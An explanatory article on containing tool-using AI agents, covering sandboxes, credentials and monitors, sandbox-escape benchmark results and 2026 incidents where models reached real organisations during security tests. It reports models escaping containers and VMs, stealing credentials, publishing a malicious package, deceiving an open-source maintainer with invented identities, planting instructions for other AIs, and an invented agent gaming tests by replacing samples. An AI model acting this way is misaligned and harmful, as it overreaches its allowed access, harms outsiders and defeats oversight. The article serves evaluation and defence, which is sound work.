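# Containment failures of tool-using AI agents: sandbox escape and monitoring gaps in multi-agent deployments

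## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions, such as running programs, editing files, browsing the web or installing software. Containing an agent means limiting what those actions can affect. Its operators, the people or companies running it, put it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. They also restrict which network connections and passwords it can use, and they monitor what it does. A containment failure occurs when an agent reaches or affects something its operators meant to keep out of reach.

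Containment is separate from alignment, the effort to give a model good aims. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it limits its actions. Conversely, an attacker who has taken control of a model's instructions gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from Claude's developer, Anthropic, similarly distinguishes training and filters, which change what a model tends to do, from boundaries, which cap the damage it could do, called the blast radius.

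### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a program that prints invoices. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such a request. A program around the model, often called the harness, combines the developer's request, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as running the tests. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back. With the error message now in its prompt, the model requests calls to open a file, then change a line, then run the tests again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the final message. One attempt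 at a task, from start to finish, is called a run, and its record is called a transcript.

The model only produces text. The harness acts on that text to change files or send messages over the network, and containment can limit those actions. But a sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox, for example, covers only the built-in shell tool, which runs typed commands. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to supply their own limits.

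Much of computer security aims to stop strangers from running code on a machine. Operators of a coding agent let it run code from the start, because otherwise it couldn't test its own fixes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes code execution as "granted by design". The open question is what else the agent can reach once it can run code.

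### The layers around the agent

When the agent runs the invoice tests, the command usually executes inside a container or a virtual machine. A container is a sandbox that shares the host computer's operating-system kernel, the core program through which all other programs use memory, files and the network. According to the technology news site The Stack, the operating system hides other processes, files and networks from whatever runs in the container, caps the memory and processor time it can use, and can block selected requests to the kernel. Because the shared kernel enforces these limits, an agent that exploits a serious enough flaw in it can escape the container and reach the rest of the machine.

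A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the simulated computer, and it generally needs another flaw, in the simulation software, to reach the real one. When Marchand and colleagues tested whether models could break out of containers, they ran each container inside a virtual machine so that a model that escaped the container would still be confined. Large cloud providers, they write, typically use small virtual machines or put an extra software kernel between container and host. Much open-source and local tooling uses standard containers instead, for speed and compatibility.

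The virtual machine is the stronger barrier, but how strong depends on the agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on its experience with GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough". Such a machine has too many places to attack, and even running it with a display adds more.

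In the invoice example, the fix needs a newer version of a date library, and the agent asks to install it. Installing it requires outbound access, the ability to send traffic from the sandbox to other systems or the internet. Operators can block all outbound access, but then the installation fails. Often they permit a short list of destinations, called an allowlist, or provide a shared service, such as a store of software packages, that many sandboxes can use. OpenAI describes such an arrangement in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Each run had its own container with a shell and tools for installing packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container and provided an internal package store so that containers didn't need to contact public ones. A shared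 service limits the outbound access each sandbox needs, but a weakness in that service can affect every run that uses it.

Once the test passes, the agent has to submit its change to the company's code repository. This requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that other systems accept as proof of identity. Anthropic's engineers start from the observation that a credential that never enters a sandbox can't be stolen from it. In Cowork, their desktop agent for office work, the user's own credentials stay on the host computer. The virtual machine receives a token with fewer rights that is valid only for that session, and revoking it leaves the user's login intact. File permissions are restricted in a similar way, so a folder can be read-only, writable, or writable with deletion switched off. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advised operators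 to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and to count every key and logged-in session as part of the blast radius, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful request into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine-looking steps, the request included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter looking for departures from the user's wishes could not have caught it, and only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have prevented the transfer.

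While agents run, a monitor may review their activity and raise alerts. The monitor can be a person, a program or a model. The simplest is the developer who clicks "allow" before each risky command. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. When its engineers added a sandbox that made most of the requests unnecessary, their number fell by 84%. A model can also do the reviewing. Anthropic's automatic reviewer catches about 83% of the actions the company classes as overeager, and the engineers use it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

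Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. Companies evaluating Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. The reason was that the isolation confining Claude also blocked that software. For now, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which its engineers concede is not the same as live monitoring.

The remaining layer of containment is a person who can stop the run. The NCSC wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown before they need it. Both agencies warn against relying on a model's built-in safeguards alone. Even when the shutdown works, someone must decide to use it. On June 27, 2026, about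 two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an alert led OpenAI's responders to unexpected activity by agents in a security test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Three ways for containment to fail

"Escape" is a loose word for a failure of these layers. In the strict sense, a sandbox escape is a containment failure in which the agent defeats a barrier that was in place, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the kernel. In a misconfiguration, a mistake in setting up the environment has left a barrier weak or missing, and the agent passes through the gap. Marchand and colleagues count both as escapes, which makes sense when the aim is to measure what a model can do. Their easiest tasks reproduce set-up mistakes of the kind found in developer tools and hastily built tests. The difference matters for preventing a repetition, though, because a newly discovered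 flaw calls for a patch and preferably a second barrier behind the first, whereas a patch won't fix a misconfiguration.

In other cases, every barrier works as configured, but the agent uses its legitimate access for an unintended purpose. Anthropic's engineers give an example from Cowork that an outside party reported to them. Someone plants a file with hidden instructions in a user's folder, and Claude follows them and uploads the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The traffic filter allows the upload because the destination is Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to function. The engineers write that "the sandbox worked perfectly," and they now think of an allowlist entry as permission to do everything that can be done at that address.

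An agent can act outside its task without being given a hidden instruction. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it gave agents internet access for a security test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and that in a small number of runs the agents used this access against real systems. Much milder oversteps seem to be fairly common. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless actions outside the scope of their task at rates of up to 17.1%, and found that none of the surveyed papers on access control dealt with the problem. This gap is perhaps unsurprising, because the obvious remedy is to give agents less access, and they were given that access because they needed it for their work.

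Some containment failures are easier to detect than others. A clumsy attack on a kernel may set off an alarm within seconds, but misuse of permitted access tends to be harder to notice. Anthropic's engineers note that after planted text has led an agent to send data away, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

Two invented cases show how the distinctions work. In the first, a company runs its coding agent in a container that should have no internet connection, but an engineer opened one last month to debug a problem and forgot to close it. While working on an invoice program, the agent downloads a date library and carries on. A monitor flags the traffic, and someone ends the run five minutes later. Containment has failed, even if the library is harmless, because the agent reached something its operators meant to block. The failure is a misconfiguration, because the agent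 didn't defeat any safeguard. If the connection had been closed and the agent had exploited a firewall bug to open it, the same download would have been a sandbox escape.

In the other case, the agent has write access to a folder of sample invoices that several teams use for testing. Its task is to make the tests pass, and it replaces the difficult samples with easy ones. Every change is permitted, and no alert goes off because the log contains only ordinary file edits. Three weeks later, another team wonders why its own results make no sense. The agent used its permitted access in an unintended way without anyone noticing, which probably did more harm than the stray download.

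That last classification is debatable. If the operators only wanted the agent to add samples, then letting it overwrite them was a setup mistake, and the case looks more like a misconfiguration. The classification depends on what the operators intended, which they don't always write down. A single incident can also involve more than one kind of failure, as the one at Hugging Face did.

### Containment before there was much to contain

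The idea of surrounding an AI system with layers like these is older than coding agents. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) concerns artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system able to match people at most mental tasks. It divides the problem into seven parts: modelling the threat, trading security against usability, choosing concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires (automatic monitors that shut the system down at a sign of trouble) and graceful degradation (keeping one broken part from bringing down the whole).

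They also graded containment by how much expense and inconvenience it causes the people who use it. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as live supervision from outside, tested with drills, or measures to keep the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is meant to hold even against a superintelligence, for example by restricting its output to a handful of yes-or-no answers. They expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any developer who adopted it would fall behind. Most of what surrounds a coding agent today is light containment on this scale. They thought light containment might help with weaker systems but would probably not suffice for a superintelligent one.

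Some of their assumptions are out of date. They pictured a laboratory that could physically disconnect its machines from the internet, with a few carefully screened people handling the system. Today, the person supervising an agent may be a developer clicking "allow" for the fortieth time that day. They also recommended hiding the details of the confinement from the system, whereas Codex puts a description of the sandbox into the prompt.

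Their security advice has aged better. Critical flaws had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at, so they proposed combining several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection to keep a single bug from defeating all the defences. They warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to raise false alarms, and that existing sandboxing tools were not designed for systems spread over many connected computers. They agreed with critics such as the writer Vernor Vinge that confinement was impractical in the long run, but saw it as a way to test systems safely until developers could build ones that didn't need it.

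Marchand and colleagues recount an incident from OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, the document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text, o1 obtained the text by using a misconfigured part of its test host. Later models have gone much further. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes incidents from that year at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thinks they may be only a small fraction of the total.

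## Tests of whether models can break out of containers

o1 got its chance because of a mistake in a test set-up. To measure how well models can use such openings, researchers have to make the mistakes on purpose. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and AISI, did this in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks that they published in March 2026 and updated once newer models had come out. In each task, a model works inside a container with a deliberate weakness and has to get out.

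### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The tasks test weaknesses in three layers of the software that containers depend on. Four involve orchestration, the software that starts, connects and supervises containers. Eight involve the runtime, which creates each container and sets its permissions, and six involve the kernel. Some tasks reproduce a careless set-up or give the container more rights than it needs, while others run old software with a flaw that has long been public.

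A security expert graded every task for difficulty from 1 to 5. Level 1 tasks involve an obvious set-up mistake that a professional familiar with containers could exploit in under ten minutes. Level 5 tasks require an attack on the kernel or something similarly intricate, which would take the same professional one to two hours. There are three tasks at each of levels 1, 2 and 5, seven at level 3 and two at level 4. Two more experts graded the tasks independently. The three experts' grades for a task never differed by more than two levels, but each pair of experts agreed exactly on only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks.

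The flag is a single line of text in a file on the virtual machine that runs the container. Nothing inside the container can read the file unless the container's isolation fails.

At the start of a run, the prompt tells the model that it is helping an ethical security company, that it may do anything necessary, and that it is in a container and must fetch the flag from outside. The prompt doesn't name the weakness. The model has one tool to run commands in the container and another to submit the flag. It can reach the network but has no search tool. The run continues until the model submits the right flag or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the first round the limit was 2.5 million tokens. Each model made 90 runs, five at each task.

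A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact text of the flag. A looser criterion would have misled the researchers, because some models' outputs include false reports of success. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and 94 in one run.

### The first results

GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 escaped in every completed run at levels 1 and 2. These levels mostly involve set-up mistakes that, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, are common in the real world. At level 3, which takes knowledge of a particular flaw or several steps in the right order, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each had a 40% success rate. Marchand and colleagues reported no successes at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the flag in 18% of its runs, and almost all of those successes were on the most direct escapes.

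To escape, a model must find a weakness and then exploit it. To separate the two steps, the researchers repeated the tasks with a hint that revealed the weakness. With small token budgets, hints greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so finding the weakness was probably the main obstacle early in a run. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5 still did about twice as well on hard tasks with a hint, whereas GPT-5 hardly benefited.

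The average success rate also rose with the token budget, and each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points. Individual tasks may not follow this pattern, and a model that fails with 100,000 tokens may succeed with more.

Many runs cost only about $1 each, so an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.2, ten runs would cost about $10 and have an 89% chance of producing at least one escape.

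### The update

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved all 18 benchmark tasks at least once when Marchand and colleagues tested it. The table, drawn from the full results, shows success rates by level for eight of the models and how many tasks each solved at least once.

| Model | Tokens per run | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Tasks solved at least once |
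|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.14 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.47 | 14 |
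| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 18 |

The paper gives three overall success rates for Opus 4.5, each calculated differently. Opus 4.5 got the flag in 44 runs. The discussion of the first results gives a rate of 0.49, which is 44 out of the 90 planned runs. The rate in the full results is 0.52, which fits 44 out of 84, so they probably leave out six runs that errors cut short. The same kind of difference explains why level 3 is 0.40 in one place and 0.41 in another. The update gives 56% and describes it as a share of runs, but the number fits the 10 out of 18 tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once.

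Mythos Preview's score of 100% also counts tasks solved at least once. It succeeded in 76 of 90 runs, or 0.84. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is therefore from 0.49 to 0.84 by runs, or from 56% to 100% by tasks solved at least once. Comparing 0.49 with 100% would exaggerate it. The 44 successes include two at level 5, so the statement that no model succeeded there in the first round seems to be a mistake.

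Some of the improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than the models themselves. The newer models had 40 times as many tokens per run, and the older models had already done better when given more tokens.

### How much a handful of runs can show

Marchand and colleagues did only five runs per task, and they give a 95% interval with every success rate, which is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the results. If someone repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For 14 successes in 35 runs, the interval is 0.26 to 0.56.

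Intervals matter most when the score is zero. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. We can treat p as plausible if this chance is at least 5%, so the highest plausible p is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. That p is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Ten straight failures are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3, and 15 with a rate of up to about 0.2. The approximation is rough for five failures, the number of runs at a single task, but the true rate could still be above 0.4.

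GPT-5 failed in all 10 of its runs at level 4 and all 15 at level 5. These results only put its success rate below about 0.3 at level 4 and 0.2 at level 5, so they don't show that no model could succeed. Mythos Preview later succeeded in 13 of 15 runs at level 5 (interval for the success rate: 0.62 to 0.96). That interval is far above GPT-5's upper limit of about 0.2, so luck can't account for the difference.

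At level 4, however, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.60, which overlaps with the plausible range for GPT-5. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten. Mythos Preview's perfect record also depends on a level-4 task that it solved in one of five runs. If its true success rate on that task is 0.2, five new runs would all fail about a third of the time.

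The other three newer models failed every time at level 4 but succeeded in a third to a half of their runs at level 5. Tasks that are hard for human experts evidently aren't always hard for models. One of the additional experts had rated both level-4 tasks as level 3.

### Unplanned escapes and broken sandboxes

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the flag by four unplanned routes. Two used default login credentials that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. The other two used a known kernel flaw that was in the same old software as the planted flaw and was easier to exploit. In one of these two cases, Opus 4.5 inferred from the kernel version that the easier flaw should be present, and chose it. The researchers closed all four routes and read the transcripts of successful runs to look for new ones, since the flag alone doesn't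 show how a model got out.

If the benchmark were an ordinary deployment, I think the default credentials would be the more worrying discovery, because they belonged to the virtual machine rather than the container.

 The virtual machine was the layer meant to hold when the container didn't, and a team of security researchers had set it up.

In the update's longer runs, models sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That is reasonable for measuring successful attacks, but because all of Mythos Preview's failures were crashes, its score of 0.84 may understate what it can do. On the harder tasks, success rates levelled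 off at large budgets, but crashes caused much of this, so the plateau may not reflect a limit of the models.

In 18 of the crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. These were containment failures because the agent affected something outside its container, even though the benchmark gives no points for them.

### What the scores leave out

The benchmark measures success under conditions that favour the attacker. Every container had a weakness, so the scores don't measure how often a model would get out of a well-configured, fully updated one. The models had instructions to escape, no monitor was running, and they had no need to be discreet. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system.

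The models also had no web search and worked within a simple harness. They might have scored higher with search and a better harness.

Another difficulty is that the planted software flaws became public between 2016 and 2024, and explanations of how to exploit them are easy to find. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, by Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), describes how this makes security benchmarks less reliable over time. Newer models have been trained on more text about the old flaws, so their scores rise even if they are no better at finding new ones. Memorisation probably contributed to the results here, since one unplanned route relied on a login key that the model had memorised from public sources. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which should help with memorised solutions, but less with flaws that are already widely known.

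### Related tests

Three other tests have similar names or aims but measure different things. Eight of the 15 challenges in Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* are escapes. In three others, the model has to get data out past a network filter, and in the remaining four it has to find planted passwords and keys. An escape counts only if the model writes a file on the host, whereas in SandboxEscapeBench it is enough to read one. One of SandboxBench's eight escape containers has no planted weakness and serves as a check.

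Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges when given hints. One of its failures was expected, because that container had no planted weakness. At least one other occurred because the test lacked the service that the model was supposed to find. Of seven escape challenges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all passed the same five. A small older model can apparently do as well as a much stronger one when the prompt explains the technique, so these results are weak evidence of which models could escape unaided.

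SandboxEval tests the environment rather than the model. According to Rashidi, it runs untrusted, model-written code in an open-source framework for AI safety tests and checks whether the framework lets the code leak data, change files or use the network without permission. RedCode tests whether agents are willing to run or write code known to be risky, using more than 4,000 cases. Across 19 models, agents were more likely to refuse risky operations on the computer than code with subtle faults.

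A company choosing a sandbox would want a test like SandboxEval, because a model's high score on SandboxEscapeBench doesn't show whether the company's own containers have any of the 18 weaknesses.

### Why the test environment has to be stronger than the target

The unplanned routes illustrate a general problem with testing an agent's hacking skills. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find a flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library on an ordinary Linux system. The container around the agent may have had far less scrutiny than the library, so an agent that looks for the easiest way to a good score may break out and read the answers. This would invalidate the score and give the agent access to the host. They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target.

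In their view, telling the agent to stick to the task is a poor substitute for barriers in the environment. Most security benchmarks ask the model to think like an attacker, yet they rely more on its trained restraint than on such barriers.

The requirement may be impossible to meet. If the target is the Linux kernel and the sandbox depends on the same kernel, an agent that succeeds at its task has also found a way out of the sandbox. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that nobody can fully protect a benchmark. One of the two safeguards they suggest is to plant canaries, which are random strings in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in the agent's output, the score doesn't count.

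In the other approach, the researchers instruct agents to cheat, and treat the environment as secure enough if none has compromised it after, say, $10,000 of computation. At $1 a run, that would buy 10,000 attempts. If they all failed, the success rate for that model and set-up would probably be below 3 in 10,000. The test would have to be repeated for each new model.

### Newer models

SandboxEscapeBench met the requirement by putting a virtual machine around each container. That may no longer be enough for stronger models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an internal safety test in which it instructed Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted sandbox. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model got out, reached the internet, messaged a researcher and published details of what it had done.

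In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes a Trail of Bits test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber had to escape a virtual machine and reach a flag on Dinaburg's own Linux computer. About an hour in, the agent's attack on a recently disclosed flaw crashed the computer. After an update, the agent escaped using known flaws that Dinaburg's version of Linux hadn't yet fixed. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source. The agent worked for about 12 hours, found several new flaws and escaped again.

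Dinaburg counts three escapes, but under SandboxEscapeBench's rules there were two, because the first attempt ended in a crash. The results also come from one tester and one computer running an older Linux release, which limits how far they generalise. The agent ran outside the virtual machine, with access into it, so that it could continue after crashes that would have stopped an agent confined inside. Still, SandboxEscapeBench contained only known flaws, while this agent found new ones in software that people rely on to contain agents.

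Results for properly configured containers are more reassuring. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes 63 runs by the security company Escape, which sponsored the article. Four models tried to escape from nine misconfigured containers and two hardened ones, on a budget of $2 per attempt. Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the same eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. A cheaper Haiku model escaped from five, and the easiest of these escapes each took under four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. None of the models escaped from the hardened containers.

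Judging by the number of runs, the models made about 12 attempts on the hardened containers. Twelve failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly a quarter. The models also had a budget of only $2, while Dinaburg's agent had 12 hours. The experiment is good evidence that misconfiguration makes escape easy, but much weaker evidence that hardening makes it impossible.

### Being able to escape and being inclined to

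In all of these tests, someone told the model to escape, so the results measure only its ability to do so. For an agent to escape in ordinary use, the sandbox must have a weakness the agent can exploit, the agent must try, it must succeed, and nobody must stop it in time. Suppose, hypothetically, that one sandbox in 100 has a weakness, that an agent tries to escape in one run in 100, and that it succeeds in 84% of its attempts on sandboxes with a weakness. If nobody is watching, that makes 84 escapes per million runs. Halving how often the agent tries would prevent as many escapes as halving how often it succeeds. The two may not be independent, because a more capable agent notices more openings.

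Tests of whether a model can escape can also partly reflect whether it is willing to try. GPT-5.2 got the flag in 27% of its runs on SandboxEscapeBench, against about half for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also used refusal language in about 46% of its runs, often asking for authorisation. In 92% of the failures examined, it gave up before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2's low score is probably due in part to reluctance, which a different prompt might overcome.

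To measure whether models are inclined to escape, researchers have to avoid telling them to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rate in everyday work should be much lower. In AISI's security tests, though, every model sometimes took prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

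## Models that reached real systems during security tests

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, although nobody had asked them to go beyond the test. OpenAI's July 21 report of the break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the incidents, and disclosed it on September 9.

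### Anthropic's four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models' hacking skills. In each exercise, the model received a fictional scenario and a machine to break into. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, and put no limits on where it could look for the flag. The model could in fact reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about the misconfiguration. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

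| Model | What it reached | Harm | How it ended | When the organisation learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data; deleted a user account | No run stopped because the target was real; the most aggressive one lost access | July 27 or later |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | PyPI, the public store for Python software, then a security company's database | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed; used stolen credentials | Didn't stop; the session timed out | July 27 or later |
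| Internal Anthropic research model (one run) | A company's internet-facing application | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | Stopped when it recognised a real company | July 27 or later |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | A third party's machine | Gained administrator rights, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's data | Didn't stop; it ran out of tokens | After Anthropic found the incident in August |

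Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on its intended target before looking for anything else that might belong to the fictional company. When it found the real company's site, it wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real. The model eventually recognised this in all four runs, and in two it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. The database it accessed held several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it then knew about.

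Mythos 5 reached the internet at around its 30th action. By the 70th, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, and it did so at around the 1,400th. It spent most of the time in between trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. It hadn't known that the company existed when it published the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. If it had stayed up longer, ordinary users might have installed it too.

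The internal research model worked on its assigned target until the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model came across the internet and used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, which it took for part of the exercise. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

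In July, Anthropic found this encouraging, because its most recent model had stopped without being prompted. The results in the September assessment were less encouraging. Researchers restarted the model many times from the moment it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these reruns. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still be likely to stop eventually, if the chances are independent. At 5.5% per ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped, and the model could do a lot of damage in that time. If the chances are not independent, the model could continue indefinitely.

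The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, identified the task as impossible and used a command that should have ended the run. The command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to end the run seven more times, but also explored its environment until it found a way to the internet. A working stop command might well have prevented this incident. When researchers reran the internal research model with permission to abandon a broken task, it always did so within four turns of losing its target.

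This run took place in January. The internal research model later found the same way out, so that route had stayed open for months.

On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the first three organisations. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and by September it had notified every affected party. The earliest of those three incidents dates to April, so at least one organisation went about three months without knowing, and the organisation affected in January went more than six.

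Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but in September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access in its security test and also switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms the figures reported in the press. Seven models made 122 runs on two simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, which took place between July 25 and 28, 2026.

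Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files, some of them malicious, and left hidden instructions where it thought other AI systems might follow them. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI's technical report calls this the clearest example the institute had seen of an agent showing sustained, potentially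 deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant. In one case, a member of the public was suspicious of a piece of code and opened it only inside an isolated environment.

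The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox. Nobody had told them not to use that access against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. But agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

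### Meta, Google and Moonshot

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in a third-party service during a test. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the hacked company's internal systems, according to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

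Google's case was older but became public later. In May, Gemini models reached the open web and broke into three companies' servers during a test run by Irregular. They used public information and guessed credentials, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that they retrieved no data. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and decided it didn't need to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Anthropic alerted Irregular to its own incidents at the end of July too, so Irregular may have found Google's while checking its records, though none of the companies has said so.

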